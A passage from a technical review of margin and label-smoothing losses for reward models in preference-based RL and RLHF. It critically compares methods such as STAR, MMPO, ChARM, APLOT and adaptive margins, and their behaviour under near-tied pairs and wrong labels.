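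We can learn almost nothing about the cap by itself from the offline experiments, because Bai and colleagues did not repeat the ablation there. Policy regularization could account for much of STAR's performance, since an agent that can't gather new experience is especially prone to overrating untried actions. STAR even scores higher on locomotion than IQL does with the true reward, so a better reward model can't be the whole explanation.

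Bai and colleagues also used human labels to teach four new skills in simulation: a marching walk, a prowl, a backflip and a high jump. Each required only 50 comparisons. People can therefore guide STAR with very few labels, but it is unclear whether the cap was necessary, because there was no matching agent trained on the ordinary loss for comparison.

### Reproducing the result

In both the online and offline versions of STAR's pseudocode, the reward-learning step refers to the ordinary loss instead of the capped loss. The 2024 paper contains the same reference. In the 2025 version, the policy update for continuous tasks also refers to the plain TD3 objective, so anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would leave out both of STAR's regularizers.

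These are probably mistakes in the equation numbers. The main text describes both regularizers, and the ablation would make little sense if the experiments had omitted them. The formula for policy regularization also seems to have the wrong sign, since it adds the penalty to a quantity that the agent maximizes. Code would settle these questions, but the abstract links only to videos.

The 2024 paper lists a policy regularization weight of 6, and the 2025 paper lists 0.1. But both report the same offline scores, so at least one of these weights presumably doesn't apply to the offline experiments.

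Independent tests of the same smoothing on control tasks have been less encouraging. *B-Pref* found only marginal gains on a walking task with 500 labels, and Cheng and colleagues found no clear benefit across four tasks. But both experiments included wrong labels, while STAR's online tests had none. They cast doubt on smoothing as a remedy for wrong labels, but they don't contradict the finding that capping the margin can help when labels are few but all correct.

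Not all later work uses STAR as a baseline. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, also trained agents on Meta-World tasks, but their baselines were PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. Their method, ROVED, addresses the shortage of labels by generating more. It uses a vision-language model to score how well images of the robot match a written description of the task, then turns these scores into preference labels. A person or another reliable labeller then judges some of the uncertain pairs. ROVED matched or exceeded PEBBLE's performance with 50% to 80% fewer of these reliable labels.

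Adding a margin cap to ROVED could interfere with how the method corrects its machine-made labels. ROVED reverses a label when the reward model gives the recorded choice a low enough probability. In the filter by Cheng and colleagues on which ROVED builds, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. STAR's default cap is meant to leave the less likely choice a probability of 1 in 20, so with that cap reversals would be rare unless the designer also changed the threshold.

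## Should near-tied pairs get the same margin as clear ones?

Preference margin regularization (PMR) sets the same target gap for every pair that has a winner. Suppose a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares two pairs of segments, once each. The true gap is 0.1 in the first pair and 4 in the second, so the labeller has a 52.5% chance of picking the better segment in the first and a 98% chance in the second. PMR's default target is 2.94 for both pairs. That is about 30 times too wide for the near-tied pair, and it has the wrong sign if the labeller picks the worse segment, which happens nearly half the time. For the clear pair, the target is too narrow. A constant minimum margin also ignores the difference between such pairs, since it requires as much separation between two almost identical segments as between a good one and a terrible one.

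Llama 2's margin varied with how strongly raters said they preferred one response, and it helped most on the clearest pairs. Many preference datasets have no such ratings, so later researchers looked for other ways to set each pair's margin. They disagree on whether near-tied pairs should get a smaller or larger margin than clear ones. Their experiments all use language models, although a scripted teacher in a control task could compute the true gap for every pair exactly.

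### Wider gaps for clearer pairs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), give each pair its own soft label. They take the difference m between the quality ratings of the two responses and replace the usual label of 1 with

σ(γm),

where γ converts rating points into units of reward. The target gap is then γm, so this is PMR with a different ε for each pair. If γ is 0.5, a one-point difference in ratings gives a label of 0.62 and a target gap of 0.5. A six-point difference gives 0.95 and 3, close to PMR's default.

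The researchers used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses to 64,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and SHP, in which Reddit users' votes serve as ratings. They chose γ by accuracy on validation data. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback with these labels scored higher on RewardBench than ordinary ones: 65.7 versus 63.6 with 2 billion parameters, and 74.6 versus 73.3 with 7 billion. The larger model's score rose from 64.7 to 70.0 on difficult chat prompts but fell from 70.2 to 64.1 on reasoning.

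Kim and colleagues also compared pair-specific targets with a uniform one using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4 graded the chatbots' answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. Ordinary DPO scored 7.40, MMPO scored 7.53, and uniform label smoothing scored 7.12 with ε at either 0.1 or 0.2. MMPO's lead over ordinary DPO is small for a test of 160 questions. Its lead was much larger on the noisier Reddit data, where MMPO scored 7.23 and ordinary DPO scored 6.49. The chatbot had scored 6.84 before preference training, so ordinary DPO made it worse.

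Pair-specific targets also limited the gaps. During a third pass through UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO's average gap on validation pairs rose sharply while its score for answers fell. Under MMPO, the gap stayed moderate and the score improved. On a set of older preference data, MMPO's mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.097, about half of ordinary DPO's 0.198.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, set margins without any ratings. Their reward models judge chatbots that play characters such as Doraemon, and they keep the part of the network that generates text. The "act-adaptive margin" is

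M = log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response),

where P is the probability that the network itself would generate the response. The loss is −log σ(gap − M). If the network is more likely to generate the preferred response, M is positive and the loss demands a wider gap. If it is more likely to generate the rejected one, M is negative and the loss demands less separation than usual. A small additional loss preserves the network's ability to generate text.

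The researchers trained one model on 4,873 expert comparisons of how well responses fitted the character's knowledge, and another on 4,600 comparisons of how attractive the character was. The table shows how often each version agreed with human judgements.

| Version | Knowledge, familiar characters | Knowledge, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
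|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Margin only | 67.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Margin and text loss | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |

The margin helps in every column, but the ordinary model is a weak baseline because it was barely better than guessing on new characters. The gains were smaller on general preference data, where the ordinary loss works well. The average score rose from 87.4 to 90.5 on RewardBench and from 66.8 to 68.1 on JudgeBench, a harder test. Part of this gain could come from the text loss, which the ordinary model presumably lacked. Margins that GPT-4o assigned to the same data gave 88.2 and 66.2, so they worked less well than margins based on the network's own probabilities.

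Those probabilities are an odd measure of preference strength, however, because a long response is less probable than a short one just by containing more words. If the formula sums the log-probabilities of all the words, as the paper writes it, M is large whenever the rejected response is much longer. Averaging over the words would remove most of this effect. The margin also reinforces the network's existing preferences, which helps if a surprising label is a mistake but slows learning if the network is wrong.

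Another way to do without ratings is to learn a scaling factor for each pair during training. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one such method, Ada-Pref, which gives ambiguous pairs smaller factors so the reward model can leave their reward gaps small. When ratings are available, recent work still tends to use them directly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from a margin proportional to the annotator's rating, so each step up the scale adds the same amount to the margin.

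### More pressure on near-tied pairs

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, do the reverse, adding a margin only to pairs with a small learned gap. Pairs with a gap below the batch average, μ, get the loss −log σ(gap − μ), and pairs above it get the ordinary loss. If μ is 2, the gradient that widens a gap of 0.1 has magnitude 0.87, compared with 0.48 under the ordinary loss. The magnitude falls to 0.5 as the gap approaches 2, then drops abruptly to 0.12 just above it.

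Under this rule, the push on a below-average pair never falls below one half, however large the gaps become. Wider gaps raise the average, which raises the margin in the next batch. For part of every batch, the growth of the gaps therefore doesn't slow as it usually would. Qin and colleagues trained for only one pass, which limits how much the gaps can grow this way.

The method improved accuracy for all five language models tested, which ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on all six preference datasets. The average gain was 1.0 percentage point. The smallest model gained 6.3 points on one dataset, while the largest gained between 0.15 and 0.72. Many of these gains are too small to mean much individually, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in all 30 combinations. The comparison lacks a version with the same margin for every pair, so it can't show that the gains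 came from singling out the below-average pairs.

*APLOT* uses a more elaborate rule with the same aim. For a preferred response i and a rejected response j, it defines a cost,

C = γS + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(gap)),

where S measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two are, and γ, here a weighting factor, works best at about 0.5. The cost is high if the responses are similar and the model gives them similar rewards. With γ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1 give a cost of 0.69, whereas a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 give 0.17.

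The method then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. It matches all the preferred responses in a batch with all the rejected ones, including responses to different prompts. Each pair's margin is the sum of its preferred response's matching costs, each weighted by the strength of the match. Matching across prompts is questionable, because preference data contain no information about how the rewards for different prompts compare. The margin's scale is also unclear. In the formulas, each response in a batch of N has a weight of 1/N, which would limit the margin to 1/N. That is too small to affect the loss much in a large batch, so the code presumably rescales it.

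The table gives accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from a collection called Unified Feedback.

| Loss | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

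The fixed margin does slightly better than the ordinary loss on three of the four tests, and APLOT does far better on all four. But the figures for the other losses come from an earlier paper by different researchers, so differences in training could explain part of APLOT's lead. A second comparison makes this more likely, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on the Skywork preference data scored 92.1 on RewardBench, below the 92.5 of Skywork's own model of that size, which was trained with the ordinary loss. Continuing to train Skywork's model with APLOT raised its score to 94.4, but there was no matching run that continued with the ordinary loss.

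### Two reasons for a small gap

These methods can use the similarity between two responses in opposite ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that if two responses are very similar, one is probably only slightly better, so the target gap should be small. In UltraFeedback, similarity tended to fall as the difference in GPT-4's ratings grew, although with a lot of scatter. APLOT instead increases the margin when responses are more similar.

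The disagreement is about why the learned gap is small. Widening it introduces an error if the true gap is also small, but helps if the true gap is large and the model has not yet learned it. The learned gap alone doesn't show which case applies. Qin and colleagues' method and APLOT in effect assume that the model has more to learn, while MMPO uses outside ratings to distinguish the two cases.

The right margin for near-tied pairs also depends on who labels them. A scripted teacher ranks even a near-tied pair correctly, so the pair shows precisely where the decision boundary lies, and training harder on it can improve the ranking while distorting the size of the reward gap. An inconsistent person's choice on the same pair is close to random. Training harder on near-tied pairs therefore seems easier to justify in simulated control than with human preferences, where researchers have tested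 it.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that it may matter less than it appears whether near-tied or clear pairs get the larger margin. In a separate experiment, they had GPT-4 rate the strength of preferences on a four-point scale like Llama 2's and subtracted a margin based on the rating. Clear pairs now got the larger margins, and accuracy still rose, from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set. Subtracting any margin strengthens the training signal from pairs that the model has only just ranked correctly, which could speed up learning regardless of which pairs get the largest margins. The training curves in *APLOT* fit this explanation. With its margins, validation accuracy passed 90% within half a pass through the data, while the ordinary methods had not reached that level after a full pass. The ordinary methods also had lower final accuracy, however, so faster learning doesn't explain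 all of the improvement.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, obtain strength from a different kind of judgement. Because strength ratings are unreliable, the researchers propose showing an annotator two preferences and asking which is stronger. If the annotator judges that A beats B by more than C beats D, then

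r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D),

where r is the reward. The gap between C and D becomes the minimum margin for A and B:

−log σ([r(A) − r(B)] − [r(C) − r(D)]).

The training software treats the gap between C and D as a constant. Otherwise the optimizer could lower the loss by reversing the ranking of C and D, which would make their gap negative. Chittepu and colleagues apply the method to DPO, where the reward is implicit. Unlimited margins made training unstable, so they clip the weaker gap to the range 0 to 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

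In the main experiment, the researchers treated differences between UltraFeedback's scores as the true margins. They used these margins instead of annotators to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the scores. They made about 120,000 such comparisons, twice the number of preferences, using two sampling methods. Iterative sampling compares every preference with two weaker ones, so each appears equally often as the stronger. Random sampling draws both preferences at random, so one that is stronger than only 10% of the others is the stronger one in only a tenth of its comparisons. Since the loss widens only the stronger preference's gap, random sampling rarely widens the gap in near-tied pairs and mostly uses them as reference points.

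The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy is measured on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The correlation measures how well the order of the learned gaps matches the order of the true margins. The win rate is how often UltraRM, a larger reward model, scored the chatbot's response higher than that of the model trained without a margin.

| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Win rate |
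|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.15% | 0.30 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.18% | 0.30 | 54.9% |
| True margin, subtracted | 71.85% | 0.35 | 61.3% |
| True margin, multiplying the loss | 72.05% | 0.35 | 53.7% |
| Iterative sampling | 79.97% | 0.37 | 57.8% |
| Random sampling | 71.09% | 0.37 | 62.4% |

A fixed margin doesn't change accuracy or the order of the gaps. True margins improve accuracy slightly and the order of the gaps more. Iterative sampling raises accuracy by almost nine points, while random sampling doesn't raise it but gives the highest win rate.

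Chittepu and colleagues attribute this trade-off to near-tied pairs. Iterative sampling ranked more weak preferences correctly but more strong ones incorrectly. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but misjudging a large difference in quality probably harms a chatbot more than misjudging a tiny one.

They support the explanation with a theorem about linear reward models. If no feature difference is longer than R and the weight vector is no longer than Λ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most

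L / log 2 + (2ΛR / n) √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of training pairs, mᵢ is the margin for pair i and L is the average training loss with those margins. The sum makes small margins expensive, since one pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to it as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. Raising the margins isn't free either, because it increases L. Random sampling includes fewer weak preferences in the stronger role, so its sum is smaller and the bound is tighter.

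The theorem doesn't explain the results well. It applies to new pairs from the same distribution as the training data, and on the test closest to that distribution, iterative sampling did much better than random sampling. The researchers use the bound mainly to explain why random sampling did better on other benchmarks, but it doesn't cover those benchmarks. The theorem also treats the margins as part of the data, but here the model produces them during training. If even one clipped margin is zero, the bound is infinite.

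The cause of the large accuracy gain is also uncertain. The researchers reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength labels at random. The accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly as they reversed more labels, even though the labels carry no information at 50%. The correlation with the true margins fell, so the model does learn about strength from the labels, but they don't seem to produce the accuracy gain. Equal representation of all preferences can't explain the gain by itself, since ordinary DPO also gives every pair equal weight. The additional training can't explain it either, because a second pass lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy to 68.4%.

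In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini annotated the preferences, and the researchers discarded the ties. All the models trained on the same 5,000 preferences. Accuracy was 62.98% with random sampling, 62.84% with no margin, 61.33% with true margins subtracted and 64.02% with true margins multiplying the loss. Random sampling still had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the subtracted margins. The researchers didn't repeat this test with iterative sampling, which had improved accuracy before, so we don't know whether it would also do so with realistic annotations.

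### Clear preferences as a property of the data

Some theory also uses the word "margin" for an assumption about the labeller. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that people rarely come close to a 50:50 split between the best response to a prompt and any alternative. For every t between 0 and 0.5, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with a probability of at most 0.5 + t must not exceed

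c · t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. If α is 0.5, halving t halves the permitted share of close calls. If α is 0.8, halving t divides it by 16. Two equally bad responses can be as close as they like, since the condition only concerns comparisons with the best one.

Luo and colleagues use the condition to bound the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest learned reward. If E is the mean squared error of the learned rewards, the regret is at most a constant times

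E^(1/(3−2α)).

Without the condition, the exponent in the bound is 1/3, so an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1, ignoring constants. With the condition and α at 0.8, the bound falls to 0.007. Clear preferences help because an error in the rewards matters only if it changes which response has the highest reward.

This comparison overstates the condition's benefit. When the model picks the wrong response, the reward lost can't exceed the sum of the errors in the two responses' scores. The average regret over prompts is therefore at most √(2E), or 0.045 in the example, with no assumption about near-ties. Near-ties are less harmful than the exponent of 1/3 suggests, because confusing two almost equal responses loses little reward. The condition gives a faster rate than this bound only if α is above 0.5.

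A margin in the loss cannot make the assumption true, because the assumption is about how people choose, and the margin changes the gaps between the reward model's scores. If labellers split 51 to 49 between two responses, they will do so whatever gap the model learns. The theorem therefore supports collecting clearer comparisons but doesn't support Llama 2's loss.

Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true probability of each choice with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% to 80% of the pairs, and regret rose as that share grew. However, the underlying rewards didn't change, so many of these pairs were clear ones with almost random labels. The experiment therefore shows that uninformative labels do harm, but it doesn't show that near-tied pairs do.

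### Choosing pairs with wider gaps

A designer can produce clearer comparisons by changing which responses people see. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. Raising N widens all the gaps the reward model has to learn, and the gap between two responses grows faster if more of the samples fall between them in quality.

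Suppose the rejected response is a fresh random sample. The gap between a response better than 90% of samples and one better than 80% is (N − 1) log(0.9/0.8), which is 0.12 when N is 2 and 0.82 when N is 8. Responses better than 81% and 80% of samples are only 0.09 apart even when N is 8. To separate particular responses, such as harmful and acceptable ones, a designer can choose a source that often generates responses that rank between them.

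Pukdee and colleagues widened the true gaps in their synthetic data by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks, and accuracy improved most on the pairs with the smallest gaps. In both cases, the gaps reflect rank instead of the original differences in quality. This makes responses easier to order, but the reward model no longer learns how much better one is than another.

### Dropping ties or labelling them

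Discarding the near-tied pairs is simpler. Kim and colleagues tried this with ordinary DPO, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than a threshold. The table shows GPT-4's grades for the resulting chatbots and, in brackets, the share of the data kept.

| Dataset | All pairs | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold | MMPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 6.93 (94%) | 7.03 (58%) | 7.07 (35%) | 7.53 |
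| SHP | 6.49 | 6.76 (83%) | 7.04 (74%) | 7.08 (57%) | 7.23 |

Filtering helped on the noisy Reddit votes and hurt on UltraFeedback. Strangely, removing only the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal scores did more damage than removing 65% of the data. Pairs with equal scores can still reflect a real preference, as the HelpSteer2 raters' consistent choices between equally helpful responses showed. But a drop this large from so few pairs suggests that random variation between training runs also contributed.

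Labelling a tie as 0.5 keeps the pair and sets its target gap to zero. Christiano and colleagues did this when people called two clips equally good, and discarded a pair only when people could not compare the clips. This distinction is useful because a judgment that two clips are equal gives information about the reward, which a failure to compare them may not.

A single tie can correct the error in the earlier example with unequal pairs, where PMR relied mostly on the nuisance feature and misranked a new pair. Suppose we add two segments that differ only by one unit of the nuisance feature, and the labeller calls them equal. The best weights under PMR become about 1.00 for the feature the labeller cares about and 0.53 for the nuisance feature, and the model correctly ranks the pair it had misranked, with a gap of about 1.5. Dropping the tie would discard the only direct evidence that the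 nuisance feature doesn't matter.

MMPO also gives exact ties a label of 0.5, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that change on its own, with ordinary labels for all the other pairs. That experiment would take few resources and would show how much of their gain comes from the ties.

A model that allows ties can give a minimum margin a statistical meaning. Luo and colleagues' theory also covers the 1967 Rao-Kupper model, which extends Bradley-Terry to three outcomes. Given a threshold η, option A wins with probability σ(gap − η), B wins with probability σ(−gap − η), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the same as Llama 2's with a constant margin of η. Each tied pair adds a different term to the loss, and that term is lowest when the gap is zero.

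The loss must include both the margin and the tie term to estimate the gap correctly. Suppose the true gap is 1, η is also 1, and people compare the pair many times. The full loss recovers the gap of 1. Discarding the ties and using the ordinary loss gives an estimate of 1.43, because only the clearer judgements remain. Discarding the ties but still subtracting the margin raises the estimate to about 2.2.

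## Do margins protect against wrong labels?

Neither a margin cap nor a minimum margin corrects a wrong label. A cap limits how strongly a reward model can fit the label, while a minimum margin makes the model fit it more strongly. Cheng and colleagues trained agents on four control tasks with 30% of the labels reversed, and the loss used in preference margin regularization (PMR) did no better than the ordinary loss. Methods that searched for suspicious labels did much better, but they can fail when the wrong labels are on pairs that the reward model can barely tell apart.

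### What random mistakes do to the gap

Suppose a labeller would choose the better of two segments with probability p, but a slip reverses each label with probability η. Over many comparisons, the share that the better segment wins is then

(1 − 2η)p + η.

PMR's average label has the same form, with ε in place of η. Random mistakes therefore smooth the labels, and PMR smooths them again. If p is 0.95, the true gap is 2.94. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the better segment wins 77% of the comparisons, and the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.21. PMR at ε = 0.05 lowers the gap to 1.06, which is what the ordinary loss would give if 23% of the labels were wrong.

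A minimum margin of 1 gives a gap of 1.93, which happens to be closer to the truth. But the margin would also widen the gap from 2.94 to 3.90 if there were no wrong labels, so it isn't correcting for them.

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better segment keeps the higher return in all these cases. The ranking is less reliable for pairs that nobody has compared. In the earlier four-option example, the ordinary loss correctly put A 0.2 points above B. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the same loss shrinks A's lead over C from 5 to 1.36 and each of the two gaps between B and C from 2.4 to 1.10, which puts B 0.84 points above A. Random mistakes can therefore cause the same kind of misranking as a cap, even with unlimited data on the pairs that were compared.

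Most pairs in control tasks get only one label, so mistakes can't average out, and a large network can memorize a wrong label. When it does, PMR limits the wrongly preferred option's lead to 2.94, as in the earlier three-option example, but doesn't reverse it.

### Adjusting the loss for a known error rate

A designer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. One method, backward correction, adjusts the labels. If g is the gap in favour of the recorded choice, the loss becomes

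−log σ(g) − ηg / (1 − 2η).

PMR adds εg to the loss −log σ(g), where g is the gap, while backward correction subtracts a multiple of g. When 20% of labels are wrong, it subtracts g/3. Over many comparisons, this exactly offsets the shrinkage caused by wrong labels and recovers the true gap. But if a pair has only one label, the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the label is wrong.

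Forward correction adjusts the model's prediction instead:

−log((1 − 2η)σ(g) + η).

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to forward correction with η = 0.05. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards the recorded choice. Both corrections in the table assume that 20% of recorded choices are mistakes.

| Gap in favour of the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | PMR, ε = 0.05 | Minimum margin of 1 | Backward correction | Forward correction |
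|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Unlike the other losses, forward correction again gives little weight to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. At a gap of 5, the prediction already matches the label. If that label is wrong, PMR slightly reduces the mistaken gap, while a minimum margin keeps widening it with a gradient almost three times that of the ordinary loss.

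### Why smoothing can help anyway

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, found that label smoothing improved image classifiers trained on noisy labels, although they also observe that the algebra above suggests it should make them worse. They gave 20% of the training images a random label. Mild smoothing raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. On ImageNet, the best smoothing setting raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, while forward correction reached 73.4%.

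The researchers also checked how the CIFAR-100 classifier handled the mislabelled training images. Stronger smoothing raised the share it classified correctly from 39.9% to 53.0% and lowered the share it gave the recorded wrong label from 17.9% to 8.3%, so smoothing did reduce memorization. But more than a quarter of the gain in correct answers came from images that the ordinary classifier had put in another wrong class. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so that part of the benefit can't carry over to preference learning.

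Lukasik and colleagues explain the result as shrinkage, since smoothing pulls the weights of a linear model towards zero, much like a penalty on large weights. In their example with two clusters of points, mislabelling 5% of one cluster shifted the boundary towards that cluster, and smoothing moved it back. Preference data lack this asymmetry, because the order of the segments in a pair is arbitrary. Random reversals therefore don't push the boundary towards one side in particular, so the example is weak evidence about reward models.

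In another of their experiments, which may be more relevant, smoothing a network's noisy labels made it better at teaching a second network. Müller and colleagues had found the opposite with clean labels. The second network's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 64.0% to 64.5% on CIFAR-100. The benefit of removing some of the noise can apparently outweigh the loss of detail.

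Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that smoothing stops helping when mistakes are common. Their theory also allows negative smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with numbers such as 1.1 and −0.1. For two classes, their formula for the best setting can be written as

ε = (ε* − η) / (1 − 2η),

where ε* is the setting that works best on clean labels. The idea is that mistakes and deliberate smoothing together should add up to the right amount. If ε* is 0.05, the best setting falls to 0.03 with 2% mistakes and to zero with 5%. With 20% mistakes it is −0.25, which gives labels of 1.25 and −0.25. Any positive smoothing would then be a step in the wrong direction.

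When Wei and colleagues added wrong labels to small datasets, the best smoothing settings did tend to move from positive to negative. This seems to conflict with the gains that Lukasik and colleagues found at 20% noise, but the formula averages over all the labels an example could have received, so it leaves out how networks memorize individual labels. Wei and colleagues accept that smoothing can reduce overfitting in a limited sample. They also report that negative smoothing works well after some ordinary training at the start, because networks tend to learn the clean examples first.

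For reward models, the disagreement is probably due to the number of labels. With 100 labels, a few memorized mistakes could do more harm than the extra shrinkage from a cap, which favours using one. With tens of thousands, the mistakes partly cancel out, and a cap mostly adds to the distortion they have already caused.

### Suspect labels in chatbot data

Uniform smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* instead tries to find the wrong labels and treat them separately. It uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labeled it only about 63% of the time.

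The team trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the learned reward gaps for each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average favored the response labeled as worse, even though they had trained on that label. One such pair, about how to study for a test, had an average gap of −5.86. The average gap was 0.003 for two almost interchangeable replies to a question about running, and 9.16 for a pair in which the preferred response refused to reveal a singer's home address.

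To check whether these averages indicated which labels were correct, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by average gap and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. GPT-4 makes mistakes and may share some of the reward models' biases, but it was not trained on these labels, and the differences in agreement are very large.

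The team then divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each.

| Training pairs, from lowest to highest average gap | Accuracy on the original validation labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing, but not highest for the top tenth |

Reversing the labels in the lowest 20% made those pairs useful training data, which the researchers take as confirmation that the labels were wrong. This is weaker evidence than GPT-4's verdicts, because the method selected those pairs for having labels that contradict the ten models. A model trained on the original labels will tend to contradict the ten models too, and so score badly wherever they predict the validation labels well.

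The top tenth of pairs instead showed the overfitting described earlier, possibly because they contain simple patterns that don't generalize. Adding a margin helped only slightly, since the gaps were already wide. Softening the labels helped more, and doing both worked best. A cap thus seems useful even on pairs whose labels are almost certainly right, because the model can still become overconfident on them.

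For the full dataset, the researchers compared the ordinary loss with four alternatives: adding a margin, reversing suspect labels, doing both, and softening suspect labels while adding a margin. The margin for each pair was its average gap across the ten models. They tested the results on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where the two agreed.

With the ordinary loss or the margin alone, accuracy on the original labels rose until about 4,500 training steps and then fell. These two versions beat the others on that test, but their accuracy fluctuated a lot on the two tests with cleaner labels. The researchers conclude that both were fitting noise shared by the training and validation labels. All three versions that reversed or softened suspect labels stayed stable on every test and did better overall. The paper still recommends adaptive margins for almost all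 preference data, which is hard to reconcile with this comparison unless the designer also deals with the noise.

The way the team calculated the margins may explain why they didn't filter out the noise. As printed, the formula places the margin outside the logarithm:

−[log σ(gap) − margin].

There the margin is a constant that has no effect on training. The results differ from those of the ordinary loss, so the code presumably subtracts the margin from the gap. For the pair about studying, the margin would then be −5.86. At the start of training, when the gap is about zero, the push towards the suspect label would be only 0.003 instead of 0.5. But once the new model has learned the same gaps as the previous ten, every pair gets a push of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. If the team used negative margins unchanged, the margins would have delayed the model from fitting wrong labels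 but not prevented it.

The margins also reflect mistakes in the data, because the ten models learned from the same noisy labels. Voting can expose only mistakes that contradict the rest of the data. If crowd workers consistently preferred a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, all ten models could learn that preference. The average gap would then be large and positive, and the margin would push the new model further in the wrong direction.

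The softened labels in this experiment don't test PMR either, because the researchers softened labels only for pairs with a negative average gap, whereas PMR softens them for every pair with a winner. They write in their summary that reversing and smoothing labels help if one can accurately identify the noisy ones.

### PMR's loss with wrong labels in control tasks

The online tests by Bai and colleagues had no wrong labels, but Cheng and colleagues tested the same loss with a scripted teacher that reversed 30% of its labels at random. They trained PEBBLE with PMR's default labels of 0.95 and 0.05. The table gives average returns for the two locomotion tasks and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks, over five runs.

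| Method | Walker Walk | Quadruped Walk | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| With truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

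Smoothing did slightly better than the ordinary loss on one task and slightly worse on three, and all four differences are small enough to be chance. The two alternative losses beat it on every task. Both give almost no weight to a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. At a gap of −5, their push is less than 3% of the ordinary loss's. This fits the earlier comparison, in which PMR left the ordinary push on such labels nearly unchanged.

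Dropping the pairs with the highest loss also worked well, but Cheng and colleagues gave this method an advantage by setting its discard limit at 30% of the data, exactly the share of wrong labels. Someone working with human labels would have to guess that share.

The experiment doesn't show that a cap is generally useless with noisy labels. The agents had 1,000 labels for Walker Walk, 4,000 for Quadruped Walk, 20,000 for Button Press and 80,000 for Hammer. The STAR experiments used far fewer labels, and smaller values of ε seemed to suit their larger datasets, but Cheng and colleagues tested only one setting of ε. They also didn't include a minimum margin, so their results don't test the prediction that a minimum margin would do worse than the ordinary loss.

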